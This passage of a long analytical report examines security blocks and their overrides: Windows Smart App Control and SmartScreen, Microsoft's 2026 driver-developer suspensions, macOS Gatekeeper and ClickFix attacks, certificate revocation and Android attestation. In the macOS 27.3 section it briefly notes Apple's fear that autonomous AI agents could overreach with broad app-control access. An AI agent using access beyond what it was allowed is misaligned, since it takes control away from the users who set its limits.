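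These invented figures describe a user who weighs the risks, which a fraud victim being coached over the phone doesn't do. A criminal who can talk someone through the settings gains more from having Smart App Control turned off than from an exception for one app, because every later program can run too. By the earlier test for allowing an override, the lack of a single-app exception probably deters honest users more than coached victims, and it increases the loss when a victim does override.

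Defender and SmartScreen, which checks downloads, keep running when Smart App Control is off. Defender reportedly monitors programs less closely while Smart App Control is on, so it presumably monitors them more closely again when the user switches the feature off. That would recover some of the lost protection, but Defender may still miss a new threat that Smart App Control would have blocked simply for being unknown.

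### Why switching it off used to be permanent

Until spring 2026, anyone who turned Smart App Control off could turn it back on only by resetting or reinstalling Windows. Microsoft explained that it wanted to be sure no untrusted apps were already running when the protection came on. It told developers the feature was designed to protect a device for "its entire lifetime".

Tomashevich (2025), in *Windows Smart App Control blocking Windows Office 365 offline installer*, reported on 16 December that Smart App Control had blocked the Office installer he downloaded from his Microsoft account page as possibly unsafe. He switched the feature off, installed Office and then found that he couldn't switch it back on without reinstalling Windows. This is one user's account, and it doesn't establish why the block occurred. But trusting an Office installer from Microsoft is understandable, and having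 to reinstall Windows to restore the protection was out of proportion to the problem.

In the invented example, suppose that the PC will last another three years and that resetting Windows takes 300 units of time and trouble. Under the old rule, a user who switched the protection off either lost 720 units of expected protection or had to reset Windows to restore it, so even a ten-minute override meant losing at least 300 units. With a two-way switch, ten minutes without protection adds almost no loss beyond the risk from the program itself. The main remaining loss comes from users who forget to switch the protection back on. If one in four never does, the average loss is 180 units.

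Under the old rule, a user lost Smart App Control's protection with the first override. They could then run any number of unknown programs without losing any more protection, so they had little reason to judge each one carefully. The rule also deterred only people who knew about it. Windows Latest says Windows gave no warning that the choice was irreversible, although a tester later recalled wording about a reinstall next to the "Off" option. A user who missed that wording faced the same irreversible loss of protection but had no added reason to be cautious beforehand.

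Microsoft took several attempts to change the rule. On 7 November 2025 it began testing a switch that could turn the feature back on as well as off (*Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7070 (Dev & Beta Channels)*, 2025), and it told Windows Latest that it was acting "based on feedback". The change first appeared in the notes to an optional update, *January 29, 2026—KB5074105 (OS Builds 26200.7705 and 26100.7705) Preview* (2026), but on 11 February Microsoft removed it from those notes and deferred it. In *Smart App Control settings greyed out*, kirbster 1 (2026), who was testing an unreleased version of Windows, reported trusting the announcement too early. The tester switched the feature off in January, restarted the PC and found that the "On" button no longer worked.

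The rollout began with another optional update, according to Microsoft's *March 26, 2026—KB5079391 (OS Builds 26200.8116 and 26100.8116) Preview* (2026). Microsoft withdrew that update because of an installation error and replaced it on 31 March. The switch began to reach more users, still gradually, with the general update of 14 April, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 KB5083769 update* (2026). This was four days after Venn received the first complaints. By the time Venn had fixed its app, it could tell customers to switch the protection back on without reinstalling anything.

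Some of Microsoft's help pages still describe the old rule, so a user who reads them may wrongly conclude that switching the feature off is permanent. The concern behind the old rule remains, because malware can get onto the PC while the protection is off.

The two-way switch works best for installers. If only the installer fails the check, the user can switch the protection off for a few minutes, install the program and switch the protection back on. If the program itself contains unsigned files, Windows will check them again the next time the program starts. Someone who uses such a program every day would have to switch the protection off every day, and would probably leave it off.

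### SmartScreen's easier override

Microsoft Defender SmartScreen is an older check on downloaded files, and users can usually get past its warning. It relies on the reputation of the publisher and of the exact file. The two features treat the same program quite differently:

| | SmartScreen | Smart App Control |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The main file of a downloaded program | All program code that Windows loads, from any source |
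| New program with a valid signature | Warning that shows the publisher's name | Runs, according to the FAQ, unless the cloud service considers it harmful |
| New program without a signature | Warning with a "Run anyway" option | Block |
| Scope of an override | One file | Every program on the PC |

SmartScreen is stricter than Smart App Control towards a new signed program, but users can easily dismiss its warning unless their company has removed the option to continue.

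Microsoft says the warning can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installs to disappear. Developers in the forum thread *Microsoft SmartScreen and OV Certificates* reported longer waits. One signed app still triggered the warning after seven weeks, and another stopped triggering it only after seven months. An unsigned program has to build its reputation again with every version, whereas a signed one can carry over some of its publisher's reputation. Paying for an Extended Validation certificate, which requires stricter identity checks, no longer shortens the wait. According to text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024), such certificates brought a good reputation automatically only from about 2013 to 2019.

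"Run anyway" also helps new software become trusted, because each user who accepts the risk adds to its record of clean installs. An unsigned program can't build that record on PCs where Smart App Control blocks it, so its first users presumably have to install it elsewhere.

### What a developer can do

The surest remedy for a Smart App Control block is for the developer to sign every file, including scripts, uninstallers and the temporary files that an installer creates. Microsoft says an ordinary certificate costs $300 to $500 a year. Its own signing service costs about $10 a month, and Microsoft signs apps in its Store for free. These sums are small for a company like Venn, but a volunteer who gives a program away may not want to pay them. Developers can also test a program before release with an audit policy, which records what Smart App Control would block.

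Microsoft may uphold a wrong detection by Defender even after the developer submits the file for review. Microsoft's *Software developer FAQ* says that the developer can then use a contact form that comes with the result, and that Microsoft will investigate further "if necessary". The developer can therefore contest the detection again, but has no right to a different reviewer, and Microsoft has no deadline for responding.

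Developers can't get a program cleared in advance by submitting it to Microsoft, either for its list of known programs or to prevent false positives. Microsoft says that consistent signing sometimes gets a program onto the list quickly. Far less often, it adds a developer's certificate to a list of trusted publishers, which developers also can't apply to join.

They also can't ask for a manual review of a file's SmartScreen reputation on consumer PCs, since Microsoft says no mechanism for this exists. One developer seems to have tried anyway. In *SmartScreen false positives*, abareplace (2026) said that SmartScreen warned about the copy of a program on the developer's website, even though the program was signed and already in the Microsoft Store. A submission to Microsoft stayed "in progress" for weeks before the company closed it without explanation. The submission process may not have been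 able to fix the problem. Another forum member suggested hiring a hundred or more online workers to download the program and report it as safe, which criminals could also do if it works.

Some developers say that Smart App Control blocks their software even when it is signed. Raimbault (2026), in *Application signed and blocked by Smart App Control*, wrote that the feature had been blocking his company's software for many customers for weeks, although the company had signed all its program files and libraries. One reply claimed that signed software also has to build a reputation first, which contradicts Microsoft's FAQ. The cause could equally have been an unsigned script or a bad verdict from the cloud service. Windows Latest describes a similar complaint about Streamer.bot, a signed streaming tool that had worked until Smart App Control blocked it. Microsoft's support staff told the user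 to switch the feature off.

These complaints are evidence that false positives occur, but they don't establish how often. An outside tester could estimate the rate by running several thousand harmless programs under the audit policy and counting how many Windows would have blocked. The result would depend largely on the choice of programs. A sample weighted by number of users would consist mostly of well-known signed software and might produce very few blocks, while a sample of small free tools could produce many.

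## Windows driver signing: the developer accounts suspended in 2026

Smart App Control evaluates individual files. For drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware or add low-level functions, Microsoft also controls which developers can get a signature. From October 2025 to March 2026, it checked the identity of these developers and suspended the accounts of those who didn't pass. The suspended developers included the makers of VeraCrypt, which encrypts disks, and of WireGuard and Windscribe, which provide virtual private networks (VPNs), though nobody had accused their software of being harmful. The decisions came from a fixed rule, not a trained model.

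### How a driver gets its signature

Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a malicious program can read any memory and disable antivirus software. Windows therefore loads a kernel driver only if it has an accepted signature.

To get Microsoft's signature on a driver, a developer joins the Windows Hardware Program through Partner Center, Microsoft's website for business partners, and uploads an Extended Validation certificate. The developer then submits each new version of the driver. In attestation signing, a common procedure, the developer vouches for the driver and Microsoft signs it without requiring the full set of hardware tests. Windows checks for Microsoft's signature on the driver when it is on the user's PC.

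A suspended developer can't submit anything, so users keep the last version that Microsoft signed, including any faults it has. Windows has a mode for testing unsigned drivers, but it turns off the signature check for every driver on the PC, so a VPN company can't reasonably ask its customers to use it.

### From the identity check to the public complaints

Microsoft announced the identity check in NatachaC's *Action Required* (2025), a post on its blog for hardware developers. From 16 October 2025, the check applied to everyone in the programme who had not completed verification since April 2024. Developers had 30 days from Microsoft's request to prove their identity with a government document. The name on the document had to match the account's primary contact, whose email address had to belong to an individual. Anyone who failed was marked "Rejected" and lost access to the programme. A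 developer with no history of misconduct could therefore fail for using a shared mailbox or not replying.

Microsoft began suspending accounts months before the check ended. VeraCrypt lost its account in mid-January 2026, according to CyberInsider. Jason Donenfeld, who created WireGuard, discovered his suspension in late March, when he tried to get a new driver signed. On 30 March Microsoft announced that the check was over and that it had suspended all accounts with the status "Rejected".

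Mounir Idrassi, VeraCrypt's developer, described his suspension on the project's forum at the end of March. The technology press picked up the story on 8 April, when Donenfeld and Windscribe also complained publicly. CPO Magazine's *Microsoft Bans Developer Accounts of High-Profile Open-Source Projects* also lists MemTest86, a program that tests a PC's memory, among the affected projects. According to Windows Central's *Not every 'WTF micro$oft' moment is a slam dunk*, Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, helped bring the complaints to the attention of Pavan Davuluri, who runs Microsoft's Windows and devices division. Davuluri said Microsoft had contacted VeraCrypt and WireGuard and that both should be working again soon.

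| Developer | Lost access | Complained publicly | Regained access |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeraCrypt | Mid-January | End of March | Between 9 April and 9 June |
| WireGuard | By late March | 8 April | By 10 April |
| Windscribe | By early March | 8 April | No public date |
| MemTest86 | No public date | By April | No public date |

The date WireGuard's account was restored is the most certain. In *[ANNOUNCE] WireGuardNT v0.11 and WireGuard for Windows v0.6 Released* (2026), Donenfeld wrote on 10 April that Microsoft had unblocked the account a day after the online discussion caught its attention. He released the new driver with that message. heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard* reports that Idrassi confirmed early on 9 April that a solution for VeraCrypt was near. VeraCrypt's *Release Notes* (2026) list a new Windows version on 9 June, with driver changes that would have needed a new signature.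 VeraCrypt was therefore without a working account for at least about 12 weeks.

### Emails that the developers say they never saw

Davuluri said Microsoft had used "emails, banners, reminders" to tell developers about the check. Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice-president, said the company had been emailing everyone since October 2025. Idrassi and Donenfeld both say they had no warning. Both accounts may be true, since the messages could have missed the right person or the recipient could have ignored them.

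A developer who was signing a driver saw the banner in Partner Center and quoted its text in *How to submit signed drivers to Microsoft*, a thread on OSR's forum for driver developers. But the developers who used their accounts least were the most likely to miss it, because they had little reason to log in when they had nothing to sign. VeraCrypt had not released a new version since May 2025, and WireGuard was preparing its first major Windows update in four years.

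The emails are harder to assess, because neither side appears to have published evidence of what arrived. heise online suggests that people who write only software may not have realised that a message about the "Windows Hardware Program" concerned them. Spam filters may also have caught some of the emails. In OSR's *Locked out of Microsoft Partner Center driver submission page*, a developer who had waited weeks for a reply from Microsoft support learned that it had come the next day and gone to spam because of an odd header.

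Hanselman argued that "sometimes it's just check emails and verify your accounts". That is reasonable advice, but he also wrote to Idrassi personally once the case was public. Microsoft could have done that before suspending the account behind a widely used security program. Its rule gave a developer who didn't answer the same status as one who submitted a false document, although silence is much weaker evidence of fraud.

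Some developers may not have broken the rule. One participant in a thread started by Eckert, also titled *Locked out of Microsoft Partner Center driver submission page*, had passed verification about a year earlier, which should have been recent enough. Another found that Partner Center listed his company as verified but him as rejected. One of his drivers had been signed on 21 October 2025, five days after the check began, so he thought his account was in order.

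### An appeal that suspended developers could hardly reach

The notice that CPO Magazine quotes reads, "There are no appeals available, we have closed your application." According to Eckert, Microsoft's help page similarly stated that "there's no further action required" for rejected developers who saw no "Fix now" button. Donenfeld, however, found an appeal process with a wait of up to 60 days.

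So an appeal did exist, although the notice said there was none. Microsoft probably treated two decisions separately. The notice closed the identity check, while Donenfeld was asking Microsoft to lift the suspension of his hardware account. He had proved his identity as soon as he learned of the problem, but that didn't restore his access. Several developers on the OSR forum also passed the identity check but remained locked out. CPO Magazine says that Microsoft's announcement of 30 March also ruled out appeals, but the passage it quotes mentions only the suspension and the ban on submissions.

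Suspended developers also had trouble filing appeals. Donenfeld had to open a support ticket, but Partner Center didn't accept tickets from suspended accounts. He opened one through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, instead and eventually reached the right department. Others couldn't fill in a required field on a support form, or went back and forth between help pages. According to another part of the OSR thread, one developer asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot for help, but every address it suggested led to a missing page. Idrassi said he had received only automated replies and could not reach a human.

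Some developers instead found that editing the email address on the account's legal information page seemed to restart the identity check, even if they then changed it back. One person regained access this way but lost it again two or three weeks later. These complaints can't show how many developers passed the check without difficulty, but the developers who complained agree closely on where the process failed.

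The developer who commented on Microsoft's announcement as dftb had a better experience. This developer was locked out on 19 January 2026, eventually received a link to restart the check, and regained access after five days. A support employee evidently had the power to fix the problem, but most developers had no dependable way to reach one.

### What publicity could do

Donenfeld had been without access for about two weeks when the online discussion caught Microsoft's attention, and he regained access a day later. He had already proved his identity and filed his appeal about two weeks before 8 April, and no new evidence seems to have emerged that day. By the official estimate, he might have had to wait until late May. He saw no malice in the suspension and blamed "bureaucratic processes getting a bit out of hand".

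Developers with smaller audiences also had to seek Microsoft's attention. One wrote on the OSR forum that Microsoft had closed a series of tickets, either for incomplete information or with a standard request to finish a verification that was already complete. The developer regained access on 17 April, a few hours after writing to a Microsoft contact on X. Another regained access half an hour after sending a similar message, but wondered whether the timing was a coincidence. It may have been, since Microsoft was also processing tickets by then.

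When developers have to use publicity in place of an appeal, those who are well known or have well-known friends have an advantage, whether or not they have the strongest case. Publicity also creates a security risk that a private appeal would avoid. A developer who announces that a popular program can't receive updates also tells attackers that any flaw they find will stay unpatched for a while.

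### Urgent fixes and the boot certificate

Donenfeld asked what would have happened if criminals had been exploiting a critical flaw in WireGuard and he had needed to update users at once. Nobody reported such a flaw during the suspension. If the driver had contained one, he could have sent Linux and macOS users a fix immediately, but he would have had to wait for Microsoft before sending one to Windows users.

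VeraCrypt's June release gives some idea of the fixes that can accumulate while a developer's account is suspended. It fixed a rare crash in the Windows driver and another that occurred when fresh installations of a recent Windows version hibernated. It also fixed a flaw that could help someone detect a hidden volume, an encrypted area whose owner wants to be able to deny that it exists. VeraCrypt doesn't say when these fixes were ready, so the suspension may not have delayed all of them. But for about 12 weeks, no repair to the driver could have reached Windows users.

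An emergency route could have limited the damage. Microsoft could let a suspended developer submit an update to a driver it has already signed, and have an engineer compare the two versions before approving the update. The comparison would be fairly easy for VeraCrypt and WireGuard, whose source code is public. A criminal who had taken over a dormant account might also describe a malicious change as an urgent fix, but Microsoft could make that harder by contacting the project through its public website as well as through the account. The review would take some staff time, but only developers who were both in dispute and facing an emergency would need it.

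VeraCrypt also had to deal with Secure Boot, a check before Windows starts that lets a PC run a boot loader, the program that starts the operating system, only if the PC trusts its signature. VeraCrypt installs its own boot loader on PCs whose system drive it encrypts, and Idrassi needed his Microsoft account to get that signed too. The certificate behind such signatures dated from 2011 and expired on 27 June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*. This raised fears that encrypted PCs would fail to start.

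The expiry of the 2011 Secure Boot certificates does not appear to have stopped PCs from starting. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) had said in February that PCs without the new certificates would "still start and operate normally". Notebookcheck (2026) reported on 24 June, when the first of the 2011 certificates expired, that PCs relying on the old keys still started. By then VeraCrypt had released its June version, which supports boot loaders signed under either the 2011 certificate or its 2023 replacement. VeraCrypt reported no widespread startup failures after 27 June in its notes for the releases of 24 October and 2 November.

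Some PCs trust only the old Secure Boot certificate, some only the new one and some both, so Microsoft advises developers to check which a PC trusts before choosing which version of a boot file to install. VeraCrypt's October release refuses to install an incompatible boot loader while Secure Boot is on, and warns users whose existing boot files need replacing. A longer suspension would therefore probably have first affected PCs that trust only the new certificate, because VeraCrypt would have had no boot loader for them.

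### The fast track since April

On 13 April Microsoft updated its original announcement, which had offered only general support links, to add what it called a temporary process for faster reinstatement. Windows Central's *The fastest path towards reinstatement* explains that a developer must first meet every outstanding requirement, including the identity check, and then open a support case and justify the business need for access. A separate form was meant to reach staff who could speed up a stalled case.

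Developers reported mixed results. One on the OSR forum said the new procedure had solved the problem. Another used the form and passed verification, but then had to file a separate request for the hardware account and was told that the account was not verified. A third sent a screenshot as proof, and support staff asked again for evidence that the account complied. On 22 June a developer reported on a Microsoft forum that Partner Center showed the company's verification as authorised and its certificate as active, but still refused access to the hardware dashboard (Friedler, 2026, *Hardware Developer Program dashboard "Access restricted - account deactivated" despite verification Authorized*).

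Davuluri also promised that Microsoft would review how it tells developers about changes like this one. Better warnings would prevent some suspensions, and the fast track gave developers a clearer place to contest the rest. Neither measure sets a deadline for Microsoft's answer or lets a developer ship an emergency fix while waiting.

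## macOS Gatekeeper: how much friction an override should carry

Apple issues the certificates that developers use to sign Mac apps, much as Microsoft controls who can sign Windows drivers, but a Mac user can open a downloaded app that Apple has never checked. Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that examines new software, blocks the app at first, then lets the user make an exception for it. Smart App Control doesn't allow exceptions for individual apps. Until 2024, making an exception on a Mac took a Control-click and one confirmation. Now the user must go to System Settings, confirm a second warning and enter a password.

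### What macOS checks, and when

A developer who distributes an app outside the App Store signs it and submits it to Apple for notarization, an automated scan for known malware. Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS* explains that if the scan finds nothing, Apple issues a ticket, which developers typically attach to the app so that a Mac can verify it offline. The signature alone is weak protection. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gatekeeper and notarization in Sequoia* notes that certificates are cheap and easy to get, so a criminal who loses one can get another. The ticket is harder to misuse because it records hashes of the exact code Apple scanned.

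Browsers put a quarantine mark on the files they download. When someone first opens an app with this mark, Gatekeeper checks that it comes from an identified developer, that nobody has altered it and that Apple has notarized it. An app without the mark can run unnotarized, so programmers can run the apps they build on their own Macs. The mark is a crude sign of danger. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Living with(out) notarization*, AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer, adds it even when people send an app between their own Macs, but local file sharing doesn't.

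XProtect, the antivirus program built into macOS, checks apps for patterns of known malware when they first open, when they have changed and when Apple updates the patterns. If it finds a match, it blocks the app and moves it to the Trash. Apple can also withdraw its approval by revoking the app's ticket or the developer's certificate. These checks are mostly fixed rules. Apple also has an engine that detects unknown malware by its behaviour, but doesn't say whether that engine is a trained model.

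Notarization misses some malware. Apple notarized malicious software, including a fake Adobe Flash installer, at least twice in 2020, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Notarization Process Repeatedly Approved Malware for Mac* (2020). The Eclectic Light Company wrote in 2024 that there had been no new case for some time, but 9to5Mac's *A note on the growing problem of Apple-notarized malware on macOS* suggests the problem persists.

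Users can get past some of these blocks but not others. The table includes the blocks on commands and scripts that Apple added in 2026.

| Block | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| App that Apple hasn't notarized | Choose "Open Anyway" in System Settings |
| App or script file that matches known malware | Use an override in the Finder |
| Malicious script running from memory | Save it as a file, then use the Finder override |
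| Command pasted from a website or message | Choose "Paste Anyway" |
| Pasted command that contains known malware | Report an error if Apple wrongly lists the website as deceptive |
| App whose certificate Apple has revoked | Wait for Apple or the developer to fix it |

Surprisingly, users can override a malware match in Finder. Apple's *Terminal and script protections* mentions this override only in passing. In HarryWarden's forum thread, *how do i open an app that apple thinks is malware*, one participant found it as a checkbox in the app's information window, but another, using macOS Tahoe, had no such checkbox.

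On a company's Macs, the administrator can forbid Gatekeeper overrides. Since macOS Sequoia, security software can record each time someone bypasses Gatekeeper. The company can use these records to find harmful apps that employees let through, or harmless apps that they keep having to unblock.

### From a Control-click to System Settings

In macOS Sonoma and earlier, users could not open an unnotarized download by double-clicking it, but they could Control-click the app, choose "Open", and then click a button in a dialog to open it. In August 2024 Apple confirmed that Sequoia would remove this override, as MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security* reported. In the first test version of Sequoia, the Control-click override still worked once the user had approved one app in System Settings. Apple removed that exception in a later test version, according to the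 developer Jeff Johnson, quoted in *Sequoia Removes Gatekeeper Contextual Menu Override* (Tsai, 2024).

Under the new procedure, the user tries to open the app, is refused, then goes to the Privacy & Security page in System Settings and clicks "Open Anyway". A second warning advises against continuing unless the user is certain that the source is trustworthy. The user confirms again and enters a password, and the app then opens normally. Apple's *Open a Mac app from an unknown developer* describes much the same procedure for macOS Tahoe. The procedure presumably still applies in macOS 27, which Apple released on 14 September 2026 (Letem světem Applem, *Vyšel macOS 27 pro veřejnost s těmito novinkami*, 2026).

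The "Open Anyway" button disappears about an hour after the user tries to open the app, which is almost the reverse of Android's one-day wait. A user who takes a day to think has to try the app again to bring the button back, but a victim following a scammer's instructions over the phone can easily finish within the hour.

Users no longer seem to be able to disable Gatekeeper completely, although Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection* says they can. The Eclectic Light Company's *Can you disable Gatekeeper and XProtect?* (2026) tested an old Terminal command and a configuration profile on macOS Tahoe 26.6. Each allowed signed apps to run without notarization, but neither turned off Gatekeeper or XProtect. Before Sequoia, the command in effect disabled Gatekeeper's checks, and the site often came across users who had forgotten to restore them.

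### What the extra steps achieve

The best evidence for removing the Control-click override is that criminals told victims to use it. Atomic Stealer, a widespread program that steals data from Macs, came in a disk image with instructions to open the program by Control-clicking it. Other criminals added malware to copies of apps such as Slack and Notion and gave victims similar instructions. The new procedure takes longer to explain and gives victims more chances to become suspicious.

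Apple calls overriding security settings the most common way Macs get infected, but gives no figures. John Gruber, who writes about Apple, asked in 2024 where the victims were if the abuse was so common. Atomic Stealer's instructions show that criminals used the method, but not how often it worked. Tsai, a Mac developer, objected instead that a harder override doesn't help someone who believes a fake app is real.

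Suppose that 5% of honest users and 15% of victims give up at each step of an override. After six steps, 74% of the honest users and 38% of the victims remain, so honest users are only about twice as likely to finish. In the earlier example, an override was worth allowing only if people were about 20 times as likely to use it on harmless items as on harmful ones. Reaching that ratio would take 27 steps, and only a quarter of the honest users would complete them.

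These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how slowly extra steps of the same kind separate the two groups. A step is more useful if victims learn something new from it, such as that the file doesn't come from the company named on its icon. Apple asks in its second warning whether the source is trustworthy, and a victim who thinks the app comes from Slack will say yes.

Like Android's screen lock check, the password requirement doesn't stop a coached victim, and it may help some attackers. Cthulhu Stealer, another program that steals data, asks for the system password as soon as the user bypasses Gatekeeper. Someone who has just typed the password at Apple's prompt has less reason to suspect a second request. Kyle Howells, whom Tsai also quotes, argues that frequent permission dialogs and password requests teach people to stop paying attention.

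### The cost to small developers

The same steps also deter people from opening harmless apps. On the invented figures above, 26% of the people who wanted an unnotarized app would never manage to open it. The developer Sarah Reichelt concluded that it had become "virtually impossible" to release a Mac app without a paid Apple developer account. The journalist Jason Snell accepted Apple's good intentions but thought nearly half a dozen steps went too far. Readers of MacRumors complained that hobbyists would have to pay Apple $99 a year to give software away.

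Reichelt's claim is probably too strong for tools whose users are programmers, since they can build the software from its source code and avoid the quarantine mark. It is more convincing for apps aimed at the general public. A volunteer can also ask someone with a developer account to notarize the app, because Apple accepts submissions from people other than the developer, but that person's account may be at risk if the app turns out to be harmful.

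Paying for a developer account doesn't prevent every false positive. Tsai reported in 2024 that a significant number of his customers couldn't open notarized apps because Gatekeeper wrongly identified the apps as damaged. The Control-click override had never worked for that error, so its removal made no difference to those customers.

### Pasted commands and Apple's response

Some attackers avoid the Gatekeeper override. In a ClickFix attack, a web page claims that something needs fixing and tells the visitor to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac's program for typed commands. The command downloads the malware. A file that arrives this way may not get the quarantine mark, so Gatekeeper may never block it. In February 2026 Objective-See, a Mac security site, relayed a warning about AI-generated instructions of this kind, which had appeared in a sponsored Google result for common Mac questions.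 Over 15,000 people had already seen them.

The evidence cited here doesn't show that removing the Control-click override caused this change. The security company ESET found that ClickFix activity rose by more than 500% in the first half of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* (2026), but the technique began on Windows and the figure isn't specific to Macs. Apple says only that attackers turned to such methods as its protections improved. That is plausible, but Apple doesn't attribute the shift to any one change.

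Apple responded in March 2026 with three protections in macOS 26.4:

- Terminal warns about text pasted from a browser, messaging app or similar program, whatever the text says. The warning appears only if the user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days and has no common programming tools installed.
- XProtect follows what a pasted command does, in any terminal program, and blocks it if it contacts a known malicious source or behaves like known malware.
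- XProtect also scans scripts written in AppleScript or Apple's version of JavaScript for automation.

The paste warning uses friction better than a longer series of dialogs would, because it adds a step for most victims and almost none for experienced users. People who use Terminal every week never see it, while those with no normal reason to use Terminal are warned that scammers often tell people to paste commands into it.

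The narrow conditions that trigger the Terminal paste warning also confused people. The blogger Dr. Drang copied a command from the web that downloaded a file and ran it, got no warning, and asked whether there was any protection at all. *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him and Adam Codega, who found that even "hello world" could trigger the warning if it came from one of 74 listed apps. Apple didn't publish an explanation for users until June, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026). Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* now explains which alerts people can bypass.

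Attackers adapted within weeks. On 8 April the security company Jamf described a campaign that avoided Terminal's warning by sending victims to Script Editor, another program included with macOS. Infosecurity Magazine's *Atomic Stealer MacOS ClickFix Attack Bypasses Apple Security Warnings* reports that the campaign used a fake Apple page that promised to free up disk space. In July researchers counted at least 100 victims of ClickLock Stealer in 33 countries. That attack also starts with a pasted Terminal command. According to SC Media's *New macOS stealer uses social engineering and coercion* (2026), the malware keeps closing essential programs for up to 83 hours to force victims to give up their password.

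The new protections do stop some attacks. *ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit* (Chris, 2026) reports that in September Apple's malware check blocked a pasted command from a fake HBO Max advertisement on Reddit. We can't calculate a success rate from one blocked attack and 100 victims, because nobody knows how many attempts there were or how many of the victims had macOS 26.4.

Howard Oakley, who runs The Eclectic Light Company, blames search engines and AI assistants for teaching people to paste commands they don't understand. Gatekeeper may add to the problem. In HarryWarden's thread, users who couldn't open a video app called Stremio gave each other several lines of commands to paste into Terminal. Some reported success and others failure. They wanted a harmless result, but like ClickFix victims, they were running commands supplied by strangers.

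### More warnings in macOS 27.3

Apple is now adding friction to the related decision of whether a running app may control other apps. In the test version of macOS 27.3, this permission is called "System & App Protection Override". Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) explains that Apple worries about what increasingly autonomous AI agents could do with broad access. Early testers complained that a menu bar reminder appears whenever an app uses the permission and can't be dismissed, even for window managers they have already approved.

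The developer Wojciech Kulik counted nine clicks to grant the permission, according to *macOS 27.3*, an article on the German site ifun.de. He also objected that the warnings mention bank and health websites without distinguishing what the permission allows from what a malicious app might eventually achieve. App Store programs, which have less power over other apps, trigger the same warnings. If a window manager and a program that really can read private files trigger equally alarming warnings, users can't tell from them which program deserves more care.

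### When Apple revokes a certificate

When an app fails notarization, determined users can still open it through System Settings while the developer removes whatever caused the problem and resubmits it. Revocation is much harsher, because it can disable apps that people already use.

Charlie Monroe, who makes the video downloader Downie and other Mac apps, woke on 4 August 2020 to an inbox full of complaints that his apps wouldn't open. He describes in *a day without business* how he emailed Apple at seven in the morning and reached somebody by phone at nine. That person could see no explanation on his account and passed the case to an internal team. Meanwhile, macOS was showing his customers a warning that the apps would damage their computers.

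Monroe regained his account after almost a day. Apple apologised and said "invalid logic in our malware detection system" had misidentified one app, Downie 4. Because Monroe had signed his other apps with the same certificate, the mistake stopped those too. Apple could have revoked the notarization ticket for Downie alone. Oakley asked why it hadn't, since Apple had promoted notarization partly as a more precise alternative to revoking certificates.

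After Apple restored the certificate, some Macs kept blocking the apps because they had stored the malware verdict, so Monroe had to ask customers to download them again. He thought the damage to his reputation mattered more than the lost day's income. Tsai's *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer's Apps* collects comments from critics who asked why no person had reviewed the decision first and why there was no emergency number. A phone call before the revocation might have prevented the mistake, but with real malware, the delay would have let more Macs become infected. Apple could have reduced both risks by blocking Downie immediately and having a person decide whether to block the rest.

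Monroe suspected that publicity had sped up his case, as it seems to have done for WireGuard. Stremio's developers also appealed after Apple revoked their certificate, and told users to expect a solution in one to two weeks. They called the revocation a misunderstanding, but their statement gives only their side.

In November 2020 Apple promised a setting that would let users opt out of its online certificate checks. It hadn't delivered one by July 2021, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *A Short History of Malware Protection in macOS* (2021). In August 2026 the same site found that the only Gatekeeper control in System Settings was the menu for choosing which app sources to allow.

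## Remote attestation: when apps and services reject the whole device

The blocks described so far take effect on the device itself, so a Mac user can get past one in System Settings. A bank can instead refuse to deal with a phone because of the software on it. The bank checks this through remote attestation, in which a device's hardware signs a statement of what software the device is running and the device sends it to a remote server. The refusal usually follows a fixed rule. The owner can't override it because the bank's server makes the decision.

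### From startup to refusal

Suppose a customer opens a banking app on an Android phone. The bank uses the Play Integrity API, a Google service that lets app developers check the phones their apps run on. The check has five steps:

1. As the phone starts, it checks the operating system against a cryptographic key. It records which key it used and whether the bootloader was locked, meaning that it would start only a system signed with a trusted key. PCs do something similar called measured boot, in which each program in the startup sequence computes a hash of the next one before running it.
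2. Protected hardware in the phone holds a signing key that the operating system can't read. A chain of certificates connects this key to a root certificate, on which the trustworthiness of the whole check depends, according to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*.
3. The hardware signs a statement that includes the result of the startup check and the date of the last security update.
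4. Google's servers evaluate the evidence and sign a verdict.
5. The bank's server reads the verdict, checks that it belongs to the current request and decides whether to let the customer in.

The owner controls the phone, but not the hardware's signing key or Google's. The community manager of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, told the Linux news site LWN that the project can do nothing about apps that demand the higher verdicts, because Google signs the responses. GrapheneOS lets users block Play Integrity requests, according to It's FOSS's *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*, but this helps only with apps that can run without a verdict.

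An attacker who extracts a signing key from a phone's hardware can forge attestations until Google revokes the key. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* calls this the only practical way to bypass hardware attestation.

### What each verdict requires

Google's *Integrity verdicts* describes three main labels, and a phone receives every label whose conditions it meets.

| Label | Android 13 and later | Android 12 and earlier |
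|---|---|---|
| Basic | A hardware key that leads back to Google; the bootloader may be unlocked | Basic system checks |
| Device | Hardware-backed proof of a locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's system | A genuine, certified device |
| Strong | The device label, plus security updates within the past year | Hardware-backed proof of an intact startup, with no recent update needed |

By default, an app's developer learns only whether a phone has the device label, and must ask Google for the other two. A phone with none of the three labels may show signs of an attack, be rooted (changed so that its owner has full administrative control), or be an emulator running on a computer.

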